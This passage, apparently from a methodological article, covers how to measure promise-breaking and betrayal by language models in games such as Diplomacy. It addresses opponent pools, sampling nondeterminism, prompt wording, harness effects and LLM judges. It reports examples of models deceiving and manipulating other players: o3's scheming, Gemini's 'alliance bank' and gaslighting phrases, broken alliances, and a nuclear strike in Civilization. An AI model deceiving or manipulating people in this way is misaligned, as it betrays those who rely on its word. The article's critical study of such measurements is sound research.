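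An effect of this size can change results. If two finalists are otherwise level and the five voters decide independently, one vote settles the outcome whenever the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. Replacing a voter from another company with an OpenAI model would then raise an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning by about 0.375 × 15.7 ≈ 6 points. Eleven of the 49 models are OpenAI's, so its finalists could often have a voter from their own company. A six-point gain is far too small to explain GPT-5.5's results, but it could matter for close comparisons, such as fourth-placed GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.7.

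Murphy acknowledges that the voting result casts doubt on his scoring method, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Estimating the effect of each particular opponent would take far more data. There are nearly 86 million ways to choose seven models from 49. Even two given models met only about 18 times on average, and one or the other won about five of those games.

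### Making the pool part of the claim

The simplest remedy is for researchers to list the exact opponents and their versions, explain how they drew them for each game, and define the result as an average over that pool. They can also report a model's promise-breaking rate separately for weak, strong and related opponents, which would reveal a Copycat. Readers then know what the result refers to, but must still judge whether the pool resembles the setting they care about. For example, an average over 49 opponents is of little use to a company whose purchasing agent will mostly deal with one supplier's model.

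Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests that DeepMind researchers published in 2021, places the agents under test among pre-trained background agents that don't change. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Every new agent faces the same background agents, so researchers can compare results from different years. Diplomacy researchers could do the same with a stored set of models chosen for different styles, such as one that keeps its promises, one that betrays early and one that retaliates. However, these models may become too weak to challenge newer ones, and developers could train their models to beat them. A model may also behave differently toward old opponents than toward new ones.

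A third approach changes the weight given to each opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to stop duplicate models from distorting a ranking. It starts with a table of how often each model beats each other model, and treats the table as a game in which two people each pick a model, or a random mixture of models, to play for them. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing their mixture. Nash averaging scores every model by its average result against the equilibrium mixture.

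In the cycle of A, B and C, the mixture gives each model a third. If the researcher adds a second copy of B, the two copies split B's third, and all the models remain tied. But when one model beats all the others, the mixture consists of that model alone, so every other model's score depends only on its games against the leader, which may be few. The method is also limited to two-player contests, with no obvious way to extend it to seven players who can choose their allies. It gives more weight to opponents that are harder to beat, which is reasonable for measuring skill, but someone studying promises may care most about how a model treats the opponents it beats easily.

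A pool of opponents also changes over time. Murphy removed some models from play because they performed poorly, cost too much or ran unreliably, but kept their past games in the data. Under the Plackett–Luce formula, a model with a skill of 1 wins 25 per cent of its games against six opponents with skills of 0.5, and about 8 per cent against six with skills of 2. Its raw win rate can therefore fall by about two-thirds when only its opponents have changed. The rating corrects for this as long as its assumptions hold, but measures of conduct have no such correction.

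When the pool of opponents changes, researchers can test some old models again in the new pool. Suppose Model X broke 40 per cent of its promises against the opponents of 2025, and Model Y breaks 50 per cent against those of 2026. If X also breaks 48 per cent in the 2026 pool, most of the apparent difference between X and Y comes from their opponents. This only works if X is still available. Researchers can keep a copy of X if its developer published the weights, but if X was offered only online, the company may have withdrawn it.

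## Why does the same experiment come out differently when it is run again?

The same seven models in the same seats play a different game each time, partly because they choose their words with some randomness. The computers that run the models also round their sums differently from one request to the next, and the harness may accept an answer in one game and cut it off in another. If another team repeats the study a year later with its own prompts, the results may differ even more, and playing more games won't remove that difference.

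### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = e<sup>*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup> / (sum of e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*</sup> over all tokens *j*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the choice spreads. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, work through an example with four candidates that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose those candidates are the places to which France might order its army in Paris. The probabilities, in per cent, are:

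| Temperature | Burgundy | Picardy | Gascony | Brest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 63.7 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 | 7.9 |

The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and scores the next token using the longer text, so a different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. In a game, the change also spreads to the other players. If the army goes to Burgundy instead of Picardy, it stands next to Munich. Germany may then label France unfriendly, write to England about it and keep an army at home, and by the next turn several models' diaries reflect the difference. Even if only one request in 1,000 produced a difference that mattered, about 75 per cent of games with 1,400 requests would contain at least one.

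Researchers have measured this variation in agents that work alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming problems. Attempts at the same problem began to diverge within the first few per cent of the text, and the overall pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that the variation grows with the length of the task, which is a problem for studying a game of 50 turns. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), researchers ran each of 432 combinations five times, and about 54 per cent of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination.

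Opponents add more noise because their play varies too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* notes that about five repeats are enough to stabilize results on question-and-answer tests. In its single-round matrix games, the share of distinguishable model pairs levelled off only at about 150 repeats.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token, can reduce the variation between runs, but it also changes what the study measures. Suppose that at a certain moment a model at temperature 1 would keep its word 64 per cent of the time and attack its ally 36 per cent of the time. At temperature zero it would never attack, and the model would appear loyal. Most people use these models with some randomness, so the attack rate at their usual setting is normally more useful. Twenty games at temperature zero may also be nearly identical, in which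 case they provide far less evidence than 20 independent games.

### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical games

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can get different answers. It happens in five steps:

1. Computers keep a limited number of digits. On a machine that keeps three, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,230, and subtracting 1,230 leaves 0. If the machine subtracts first, 1,230 − 1,230 + 4 gives 4. The order of the additions therefore matters.
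2. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions. The chip splits long sums into groups and then adds up the subtotals, so different groupings round differently.
3. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest grouping depends on the size of the batch.
4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
5. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which of them comes first. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

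*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the differences to the other requests a server receives, which a single user can't predict. The post argues that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers every time. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but according to the post this plays no part when a model is answering.

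The company's researchers then asked Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that always group the numbers the same way, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26.

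Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a very small model process the same texts alone and then in batches of 32. The model's top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 per cent), all of them near-ties. When the model processed the texts alone twice, nothing changed. Even rare changes add up over a long answer. In a later test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of the answers differed somewhere between the two settings.

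The same researchers found that batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54 per cent of positions in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens. The result for the longer texts was an accident of how the software divides the work. A researcher who tested only those texts would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same scores for the same text.

Changing the number or type of chips also changes a model's answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially sensitive. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), they diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens when the hardware changed. The same paper reports that the routines from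 Thinking Machines Lab still give different results on different types of chip.

Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can reproduce its outputs exactly if they accept slower runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to do this in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Users of a commercial service usually can't. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but it doesn't fix the rounding. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still produced occasional differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text.

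For most studies of alliances, rounding is a minor problem. In the example of the army in Paris, sampling at temperature 1 picks a token other than the top one more than a third of the time, while rounding changed the top token in about one case in 500. A confidence interval based on whole games already includes the variation from both. Rounding matters mainly to researchers who rely on temperature zero or a seed to recreate a particular game.

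### One model name, several models

The same open model can perform better on one company's servers than on another's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* attributes the differences partly to the hosts' serving software, to the template that marks where each speaker's text begins, and to quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Running more games averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove the difference caused by a host's heavy quantization.

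Suppose a team tests Model A in March and Model B in June, always against six copies of the same open model. If the host compresses the open model in April and it starts making more illegal orders, B faces weaker opponents than A did and gets a better score. The team can avoid this by alternating the games (A, B, A, B), so that any change affects both models.

Models that a company offers only through its own service can change in the same way. Duffy and colleagues list two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 6 May and 5 June 2025, so a paper that reported only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" wouldn't identify which one played. Their list also includes dated names such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which normally refer to a fixed version, and undated names such as gpt-4o, which the company may later point to a newer one. GPT-4o also judged which promises the players had broken, so if a later study uses the same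 name for its judge, the promise-breaking rate could change even if the players haven't. Once the company retires a model, nobody can run the study again, and researchers can only reanalyze the saved records.

### Prompts that tell a model to attack

Prompt wording can change a model's play more than any factor covered so far. Early in their project, Duffy and colleagues noticed that models kept ordering their units to hold, which captures nothing. They rewrote the instructions three times and counted how often Mistral-Small, a small model from Mistral AI, ordered a hold.

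| Prompt | What it added | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of priorities, with the model's own attacks first and support for allies second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY" | 24.1% |

With version 3, 66.1 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. The model would look defensive to a researcher who saw only the first row and aggressive to one who saw only the last. Version 3 also raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten, and the model captured nearly twice as many centres with it as with the basic prompt.

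The slogan in version 3 is also false, since players often have to hold a province to win. It worked as coaching, but it makes the behaviour useless as evidence of a model's natural aggression. Version 3 also has the model fill in the number of centres it will capture, which "must be >0". Once all 34 centres have owners, a model that obeys must plan to attack somebody every turn, and its ally may be the easiest target. Version 1 tells the model to put its allies' moves second. Models given these instructions will probably break more promises, but nobody has measured this. Duffy and colleagues compared the versions only on orders, centres and wins.

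Some of the extra wins may have come from a better understanding of the rules rather than from aggressive wording. Version 3 also contained more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded more often.

A plainer prompt doesn't reveal a model's natural character either. Duffy and colleagues deliberately kept the basic prompts in their benchmark minimal, but these still tell each player to "Expand aggressively" and to avoid passive holds, and the order prompt sets the goal of controlling 18 centres and adds that "Nothing else will do". Without such instructions, a model still has to guess what kind of play the researcher wants. A high rate of holds may then mean that the model is peaceful, or that it doesn't know how to attack. Duffy and colleagues suspect the second, because models have probably seen little writing about Diplomacy strategy.

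Models also respond differently to the same wording. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* tested 2025 models as France against weaker opponents, using basic and aggressive prompts. GPT-5 went from a "patsy" to a strong player when the prompt told it to attack. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model with basic prompts, but o3 led overall. The exact order may be luck, since each result comes from about 20 games. But if GPT-5 does gain much more from coaching than Claude, a study with one prompt can't show which of them is the better player, or the more aggressive one.

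### Time limits, retries and memory

The harness can also change how a model treats its allies, even without aggressive wording. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's requests in the harness of Duffy and colleagues miss the 30-second limit and end in the default, a hold or silence. Over 50 turns, the model's whole army would stand still for about one turn, and the model would stay silent for about three rounds of negotiation.

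When a model times out and its units hold by default, the hold can keep or break a promise. It keeps France's promise to stay out of Burgundy, for example, but breaks a promise to support a German attack. A slow model will therefore look more trustworthy to its neighbours and less reliable to its allies than it is. Silence can also harm an alliance, because an ally that gets no answer may suspect betrayal. Timeouts probably aren't spread evenly, since a reasoning model is likely to take longest when the position is complicated, which is when alliances tend to break, and a busy server slows every model.

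Retries distort the results in a less obvious way, by favouring orders that are easier to write. In this harness, an order to support an ally is harder to write than an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each time a model is asked for an order, it is equally likely to try to support its ally or to attack, and that the harness rejects 40 per cent of the support orders but only 5 per cent of the attacks. On the first try, the model gets a legal support order through in 30 per cent of turns and a legal attack in 47.5 per cent. If the harness keeps asking until an order is legal, the model ends up supporting its ally in 30 / 77.5 ≈ 39 per cent of turns instead of 50. If the researcher stores only the final orders, the model will seem to have tried to support its ally less often than it did.

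Results also depend on how much of the game's history the harness keeps in the prompt. Duffy and colleagues found that models tended to be influenced by orders from earlier turns, and that Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often without this history in the prompt. But the history also shows who attacked whom, so a model without it may go back to cooperating with a player that betrayed it, unless it wrote the attack in its diary.

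Having the models summarize their negotiations may also affect their conduct, because the prompt for the summary includes a question about whether they intend to keep their agreements. A model that gets this question every turn may consider breaking a promise when it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers can test each of these features by changing only that one, for example by showing half of the players the full messages when they choose their orders. They can do this with little compute by replaying saved positions.

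### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Repeating a run means getting the same game again, word for word. This helps with finding errors, such as an attack that the harness misread, and with checking somebody else's records. But 20 exact copies of a game provide no more evidence about a model than one copy. Reproducing a finding means playing new games and reaching the same conclusion, preferably with somebody else's harness. A finding about alliances needs to be reproduced in this way, and none of the new games has to match an earlier one.

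Both become easier if the researcher fixes some things and records others. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging every step of an agent's run, from the text it received to the action that the software extracted, and not only the final result. For a long game, this could look as follows:

| What can vary | Keep fixed | Record for every request |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings | The settings, any seed, and the complete answer |
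| The model | A dated version or a stored copy, for the players and the judge | The exact model name, the host and the time |
| The harness | Code, prompts, time limit, number of retries | The exact text the model received, every rejected answer, and every default move |

Marking the default moves lets a researcher calculate the promise-breaking rate with and without them. If the two rates differ much, the result depends on the time limit.

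Fixing the prompt makes a study easier to repeat, but the result then applies to that prompt only. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the model has to vary the wording on purpose. Suppose a model's true promise-breaking rate varies from one reasonable prompt to another with a standard deviation of *s*<sub>p</sub>, and from game to game under the same prompt with a standard deviation of *s*<sub>g</sub>. With *k* prompts and *n* games in total, divided equally among them, the standard error of the average is

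√(*s*<sub>p</sub>² / *k* + *s*<sub>g</sub>² / *n*)

Suppose that *s*<sub>p</sub> is 8 percentage points for the invented model from earlier, whose variance between games was 350. For 56 games under a single prompt, the usual calculation gives a standard error of √(350 / 56) = 2.5 points. But if the result is used to estimate how the model behaves across reasonable prompts, its standard error is √(64 + 6.25) ≈ 8.4 points. Splitting the same 56 games evenly among eight prompts reduces this to √(8 + 6.25) ≈ 3.8 points. With a single prompt, it would stay above 8 points however many games were played.

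Researchers should write the prompts before they see any results. The prompts can differ in tone, length and the order of the information, but all should state the same rules and the same goal, because telling a model that a shared draw is acceptable changes the task. They should leave out advice on strategy, such as the value of holding, unless the study is about the advice. Researchers should also avoid tuning the prompts on one of the models they compare. Duffy and colleagues improved their prompts mainly with Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, both from Mistral AI, and wording that suits those models may not suit others. Tuning a separate prompt for each model is a fair way to measure how well each can play, but it makes their behavior hard to compare because the differences may come from the tuning.

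A study that compares models should test every model with every prompt and report the results for each prompt as well as the average. If Model A breaks more promises than Model B with all eight prompts, the wording is unlikely to be the reason. If A breaks more promises with four prompts and fewer with the other four, the average is weak evidence about either model, and the researcher should look for what the prompts in each group have in common.

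## How far can transcripts and betrayal counts be trusted?

Many of the best-known claims about which models betray their allies rest on a few passages from game transcripts. Others rest on counts of kept and broken promises, as labeled by a person or another model. Balanced seats, varied opponents and varied prompts don't fix the problems with either kind of evidence.

### Who chose the episode, and from how many games?

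When Every launched AI Diplomacy in 2025, it portrayed o3 as a schemer that manipulated other models, and Claude Opus 4 as unwilling to betray anyone. The announcement gave no exact number of games, but *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, an Every newsletter about the contest, puts it at dozens. If that means 36 games and the 18 models shared the seats equally, each model played 14. A model that betrays an ally in one game out of ten would still betray no one in 14 games about 23 per cent of the time.

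The people who ran the contest also chose what to publish, and they were hoping for betrayal. Every wrote on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that seeing whether the models could lie and betray was "the cherry on top". At about 200 requests per player per game, a model writes about 2,800 answers in 14 games. If it makes a sinister remark once in 1,000 answers, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will appear. Every's launch article opens with such a remark, a threat from DeepSeek's R1 that "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and calls the aggression unprompted. That description is wrong if the contest used prompts like the ones Duffy and colleagues later published, which tell every player to expand aggressively.

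The promise counts of Duffy and colleagues don't test either portrait, because they cover neither o3 nor any Claude model. The closest measurement is the labels that players give each other. Most models rated other countries as less friendly when they themselves held more supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 was an exception. This is consistent with the portrait of Claude as peaceful, though a player can label a neighbour "Friendly" and still attack it.

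The most famous episode in the So Long Sucker project is Gemini's "alliance bank", in which it kept the chips it was holding for other players, but how often this happened is unknown. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 23 mentions of the bank without giving the number of games they came from. Players who discuss a bank will repeat the word, so the mentions could come from 23 games or from two or three. About 73 of the project's 146 games allowed conversation (a figure worked out from its win rates), so the scheme appeared in somewhere between 3 and 32 per cent of those. The longer version reports that the phrase appeared seven times in 607 games in which people played against the models. Gemini 3 Flash played in at least 256 of those games, so it mentioned a bank in at most about 3 per cent of them.

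The article's main example comes from turn 17, just before Gemini won. Three-chip games lasted about 17 turns, so the example probably comes from a short game, although the article argues that this kind of manipulation stays hidden in simple games.

The project also counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" by Gemini: "Look at the board" (89 times), "Obviously" (67), "As promised" (45) and "You're hallucinating" (36). A player can use any of them honestly. Kimi K2 had trouble keeping track of the chips, so telling it that it was hallucinating may have been a fair correction. In the games against people, 1,000 of the 1,245 counted phrases were "as promised", which a player might also write after keeping its word.

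*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes how a language-model agent, playing Civilization VI through software the author built, destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices on turn 305. The agent had been winning, but French culture had been spreading for about a hundred turns and was about to win France the game. The agent sees only the information it requests. For example, it learns about enemy units near its cities only if it requests a list of its own units. It recognized the cultural threat late and used the nuclear devices after every other response it tried had failed, but France still won.

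This account usefully shows how an agent can end up using nuclear weapons in a game. It suggests that the software was as responsible as the model, since a person looking at the map might have noticed France earlier. The author chose the episode for its drama and put it in the title. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher would need to know how many games reached a point where the agent was losing and could build such weapons.

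### 780,000 words from 21 games

A long transcript can make a small study seem larger than it is. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has two models lead rival nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, and then choose a public signal of their intentions and a private action, which may not match the signal. The actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each has a number that the models don't see, such as 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. A two-player game has no alliances, but researchers face the same problem as in multiplayer games of comparing private reasoning, public statements and actions.

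In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. They wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or about 37,000 words per game. Longer transcripts would not add to the 21 game results.

The wins and losses, without the self-play games, were:

| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
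|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Payne emphasizes that GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent when the scenario had a deadline, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. If deadlines made no difference, a change as large as either of these would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Both changes also come partly from the same six games, in which Claude beat GPT-5.2 all three times without a deadline and lost all three times with one. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents changed too, since it faced Claude in three of its four games without a deadline but in only three of its eight with one.

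Payne writes that his 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish robust statistical confidence in all the findings, that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. He also notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

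Counting actions instead of games also makes the sample look larger than it is. The models chose about 650 actions and never made a concession, such as giving up some territory, but those choices came from only 21 games. If some player made a concession in 13 per cent of all such games, a sample of 21 games would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time.

The study also shows how an accident can look like treachery in a transcript. When a player chooses a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes replaces it with a more extreme one, and only that player learns that this was an accident. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Payne explains, it chose 725, a large nuclear campaign, which was exactly what it had signaled, but an accident turned this into all-out war, recorded as an action of 1,000. Yet he also describes the model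 as having built up a reputation and then exploited it to strike, and several notes under the transcripts describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

It isn't clear whether a signal could mislead an opponent about the action it goes with. One part of Payne's appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but another specifies that the opponent sees them only on the next turn, after the action. If the second description is right, a false signal could damage a player's reputation or make it look unpredictable, but it couldn't hide the action.

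### A chart that reverses the story

In September 2026, a chart on social media ranked Claude models first for lying and betrayal in Diplomacy, the opposite of what was reported in 2025. The chart is unverified, and without the benchmark behind it, nobody can check which Claude versions played, how many games they played, or what counted as a lie.

Even if the chart is accurate, it doesn't show that Claude became less honest. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been described in two opposite ways. It was one of the 18 models in the contest that gave Every the impression that Claude often preferred peace to victory. Payne, writing about the nuclear game, calls the same model "a calculating hawk" because it announced its actions accurately when little was at stake but usually went further than it had announced once it used nuclear threats or weapons. These descriptions come from different games, with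 different prompts and opponents.

How betrayals are counted can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A makes 60 promises per game and breaks 12 of them, while Model B makes 10 and breaks five. Model A is worse by the number of promises broken per game, but Model B is worse by the share broken (50 per cent to 20). A model that makes many promises can look bad on the first measure even if it is fairly reliable.

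Several other differences could have the same effect. A prompt that demands an outright win gives a model more reason to betray than one that accepts a shared draw. A model that has improved at the game will lead more often, and leaders attack more neighbours. A new judge may count things that the old one ignored. A ranking of many models from a few games each will put some model at the top by chance. The 2025 description may also have been wrong, since it came from selected episodes. Researchers could separate these explanations by running Claude Opus 4 and a current Claude model in the same benchmark, if the older model is still available.

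### What an episode can establish

A single transcript can prove that a behavior is possible. One game in which Claude Opus 4 knowingly broke a promise would refute the claim that it refuses to betray anyone, though no number of loyal games could prove that claim. A transcript can also show how a behavior came about, as the story of Toulouse does, but not how often it occurs or whether another model would do it less.

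Episodes would be better evidence if researchers followed four rules:

1. Fix the sampling rule before playing. For example, publish the first broken promise in every game, or the messages from five turns drawn at random.
2. Report a denominator. "Gemini proposed an alliance bank in 6 of 73 games with conversation" is a finding (the 6 is invented), but "Gemini proposed an alliance bank" is not enough to compare it with other models.
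3. Have at least two people code the passages without knowing which model wrote them or who won. Someone who knows that a quiet player won in the end will read its earlier restraint as a trick.
4. Publish all the logs, so that others can look for the episodes that the researchers left out.

The last rule is the easiest to follow. Payne has published his code and full results, and Duffy and colleagues have published their code and a dataset. Hiding the model's name may not satisfy the third rule, since an experienced reader might recognize the model's style. Researchers can check this by asking the coders to guess the model.

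### Diaries as evidence of intent

The summaries that models write before their orders in the harness of Duffy and colleagues can help to tell a betrayal from a mistake, because the prompt asks whether the model intends to keep its agreements. Comparing the answer with the orders gives a rough classification:

| What the model wrote before its orders | The orders keep the promise | The orders break the promise |
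|---|---|---|
| It will keep the promise | Kept | Mistake or change of mind |
| It will break the promise | Mistake or change of mind | Betrayal |
| Nothing about the promise | Kept, perhaps by luck | Possibly forgotten |

Models should write their plans before they give their orders, because a model that explains its orders afterwards can make up a reason. *When Agents Lie* also collects the plan first, and in its games with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the deviations from an announcement were already in the private plan.

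Even a plan written in advance may not drive the choice. Payne raises this question about his own study. In support of the view that the reasoning guided the choices, he notes that the models wrote it before they acted, and that Claude's stated limit on escalation matched the highest level it ever chose. But GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately in the games without deadlines and then didn't act on it. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. Payne also requires the models to explain how their action relates to their forecast, so they will give an explanation whether or not it guided the choice.

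Researchers can test how much a model's diary influences its orders by editing the diary. They can take a saved position in which the model has written that it will support its ally, change the sentence to say that it will attack, and ask the model for orders many times with each version. If the orders are the same either way, the sentence has little influence on them.

A lack of recorded private thoughts is also hard to interpret. The So Long Sucker project gave its models an optional tool for private thoughts, which GPT-OSS never used. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* concluded that GPT-OSS had no private reasoning and was therefore not lying but "bullshitting", or making claims without caring whether they were true. But a model that ignores an optional tool may still reason in text that the harness doesn't store. The project also reports 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts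 contradicted its public messages. Apart Research's breakdown attributes nine of these to GPT-OSS, which recorded no private thoughts, so the count must include something else.

A diary may show that a model planned an attack without showing that it knowingly broke a promise. In the game where Kimi K2, playing France, threatened Italy and later invaded it, Duffy and colleagues quote a diary entry in which Kimi notes that an army in Tuscany could move to Rome and disrupt Italy's defences. The quoted entry doesn't mention any agreement. Kimi clearly meant to attack, but it may have forgotten its promise or never considered itself bound by one.

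### Counting broken promises with a language model

Counts avoid the problem of selected episodes because they include every promise the method records. But the method doesn't record every promise. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models, and when the first GPT-4o judge found several promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. The second judge looked only at France's next set of orders. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2, a gap of 16 points. If the games varied as much as those of the invented model in the first section, the gap would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant with eight games per model. But Kimi's games varied less than the others', so the gap may be real.

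The instructions to the judges can lead them to record false betrayals in several ways. Suggestions such as "Let's..." and "We should..." count as implicit agreements. Suppose France writes to Russia, "Let's attack Germany together", and Russia refuses. If France then leaves Germany alone, the judge may record a broken promise. Conditional promises have the same problem, because the second judge receives the promises and the actions that followed, but not the replies.

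The method also misses real betrayals. In the fall of 1906, Kimi threatened Italy but offered to move a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone if Italy gave way. The army went to Tuscany, and the invasion came only in the spring of 1908. Duffy and colleagues present this as a betrayal, but their count covers only the next set of orders, so it would probably record the 1906 promise as kept.

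The percentage of promises broken, shown in the table, depends heavily on the kind of promise. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one shows what each model's overall rate would be if it made the same mix of promises as Kimi.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support | Overall, own mix | Overall, Kimi's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51 | 51 |
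| Mistral-Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 34 | 40 |

Kimi has the highest overall rate of broken promises, partly because 48 per cent of its promises were about joint attacks, which all four models often failed to carry out. Only 5 per cent of Mistral-Small's promises were about joint attacks. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi, it would have the highest rate, although its rate for joint attacks is based on few promises. Gemini has the lowest rate with or without this adjustment.

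The four models may have broken the promises that were hardest to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order that the harness doesn't list. This explanation is simpler than the one Duffy and colleagues suggest, which is that models understand strategic disadvantages and break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

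### What 84 per cent agreement means

To check the judges, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, at different temperatures. The three versions agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. With *p*<sub>o</sub> = 0.84 and κ = 0.5, *p*<sub>e</sub> must be 0.68, because (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Two judges who labelled messages at random, each using one label 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, would agree that often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The judges agreed on 42 of 50 messages, when about 34 would be expected by chance, so their agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. Duffy and colleagues use the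 usual term for this, moderate agreement.

Three runs of one model can agree on the same mistake, so the figure measures GPT-4o's consistency, not its accuracy. The check also used messages, so it probably tested the judge that finds promises, not the one that decides whether the player broke them. Comparing both judges' decisions with those of people who have read the same messages and orders would address both problems.

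### Invalid orders that look like betrayals

Suppose two models both deliberately break 25 per cent of their promises, and every other promise depends on a single order. The game engine rejects 6 per cent of the first model's orders and 14 per cent of the second's, the lowest and highest rates in the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues. If each rejected order breaks the promise, their promise-breaking rates are:

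25 + 75 × 0.06 = 29.5 per cent

25 + 75 × 0.14 = 35.5 per cent

The second model looks 6 points less trustworthy only because it makes more mistakes. If a promise requires two orders and the engine rejects 10 per cent of all orders, a loyal model would break 19 per cent of its promises (1 − 0.9²). Errors can also hide a betrayal. When the engine rejects an attack order, the unit holds by default, so a model that promised not to attack appears to have kept its promise.

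For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn rises as they gain units, though o3's barely rises. If the share of invalid orders rises too, a model may seem to become more treacherous as it gets stronger, when it is only making more mistakes with a larger army. Even a legal support order may fail if an enemy attacks the supporting unit or the ally moves elsewhere. A judge who sees only the failure may blame the player who ordered the support.

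If the harness stores every attempted order, researchers can separate these cases. For each promise a player didn't keep, they can check whether any of the player's attempted orders would have kept it. They can then report how many promises players kept, how many they tried and failed to keep, and how many they didn't try to keep.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and researchers describe them with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of broken promises that the judge labels as broken, and specificity is the share of kept promises that it labels as kept. If the true promise-breaking rate is *p*, the rate the judge reports is

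reported rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

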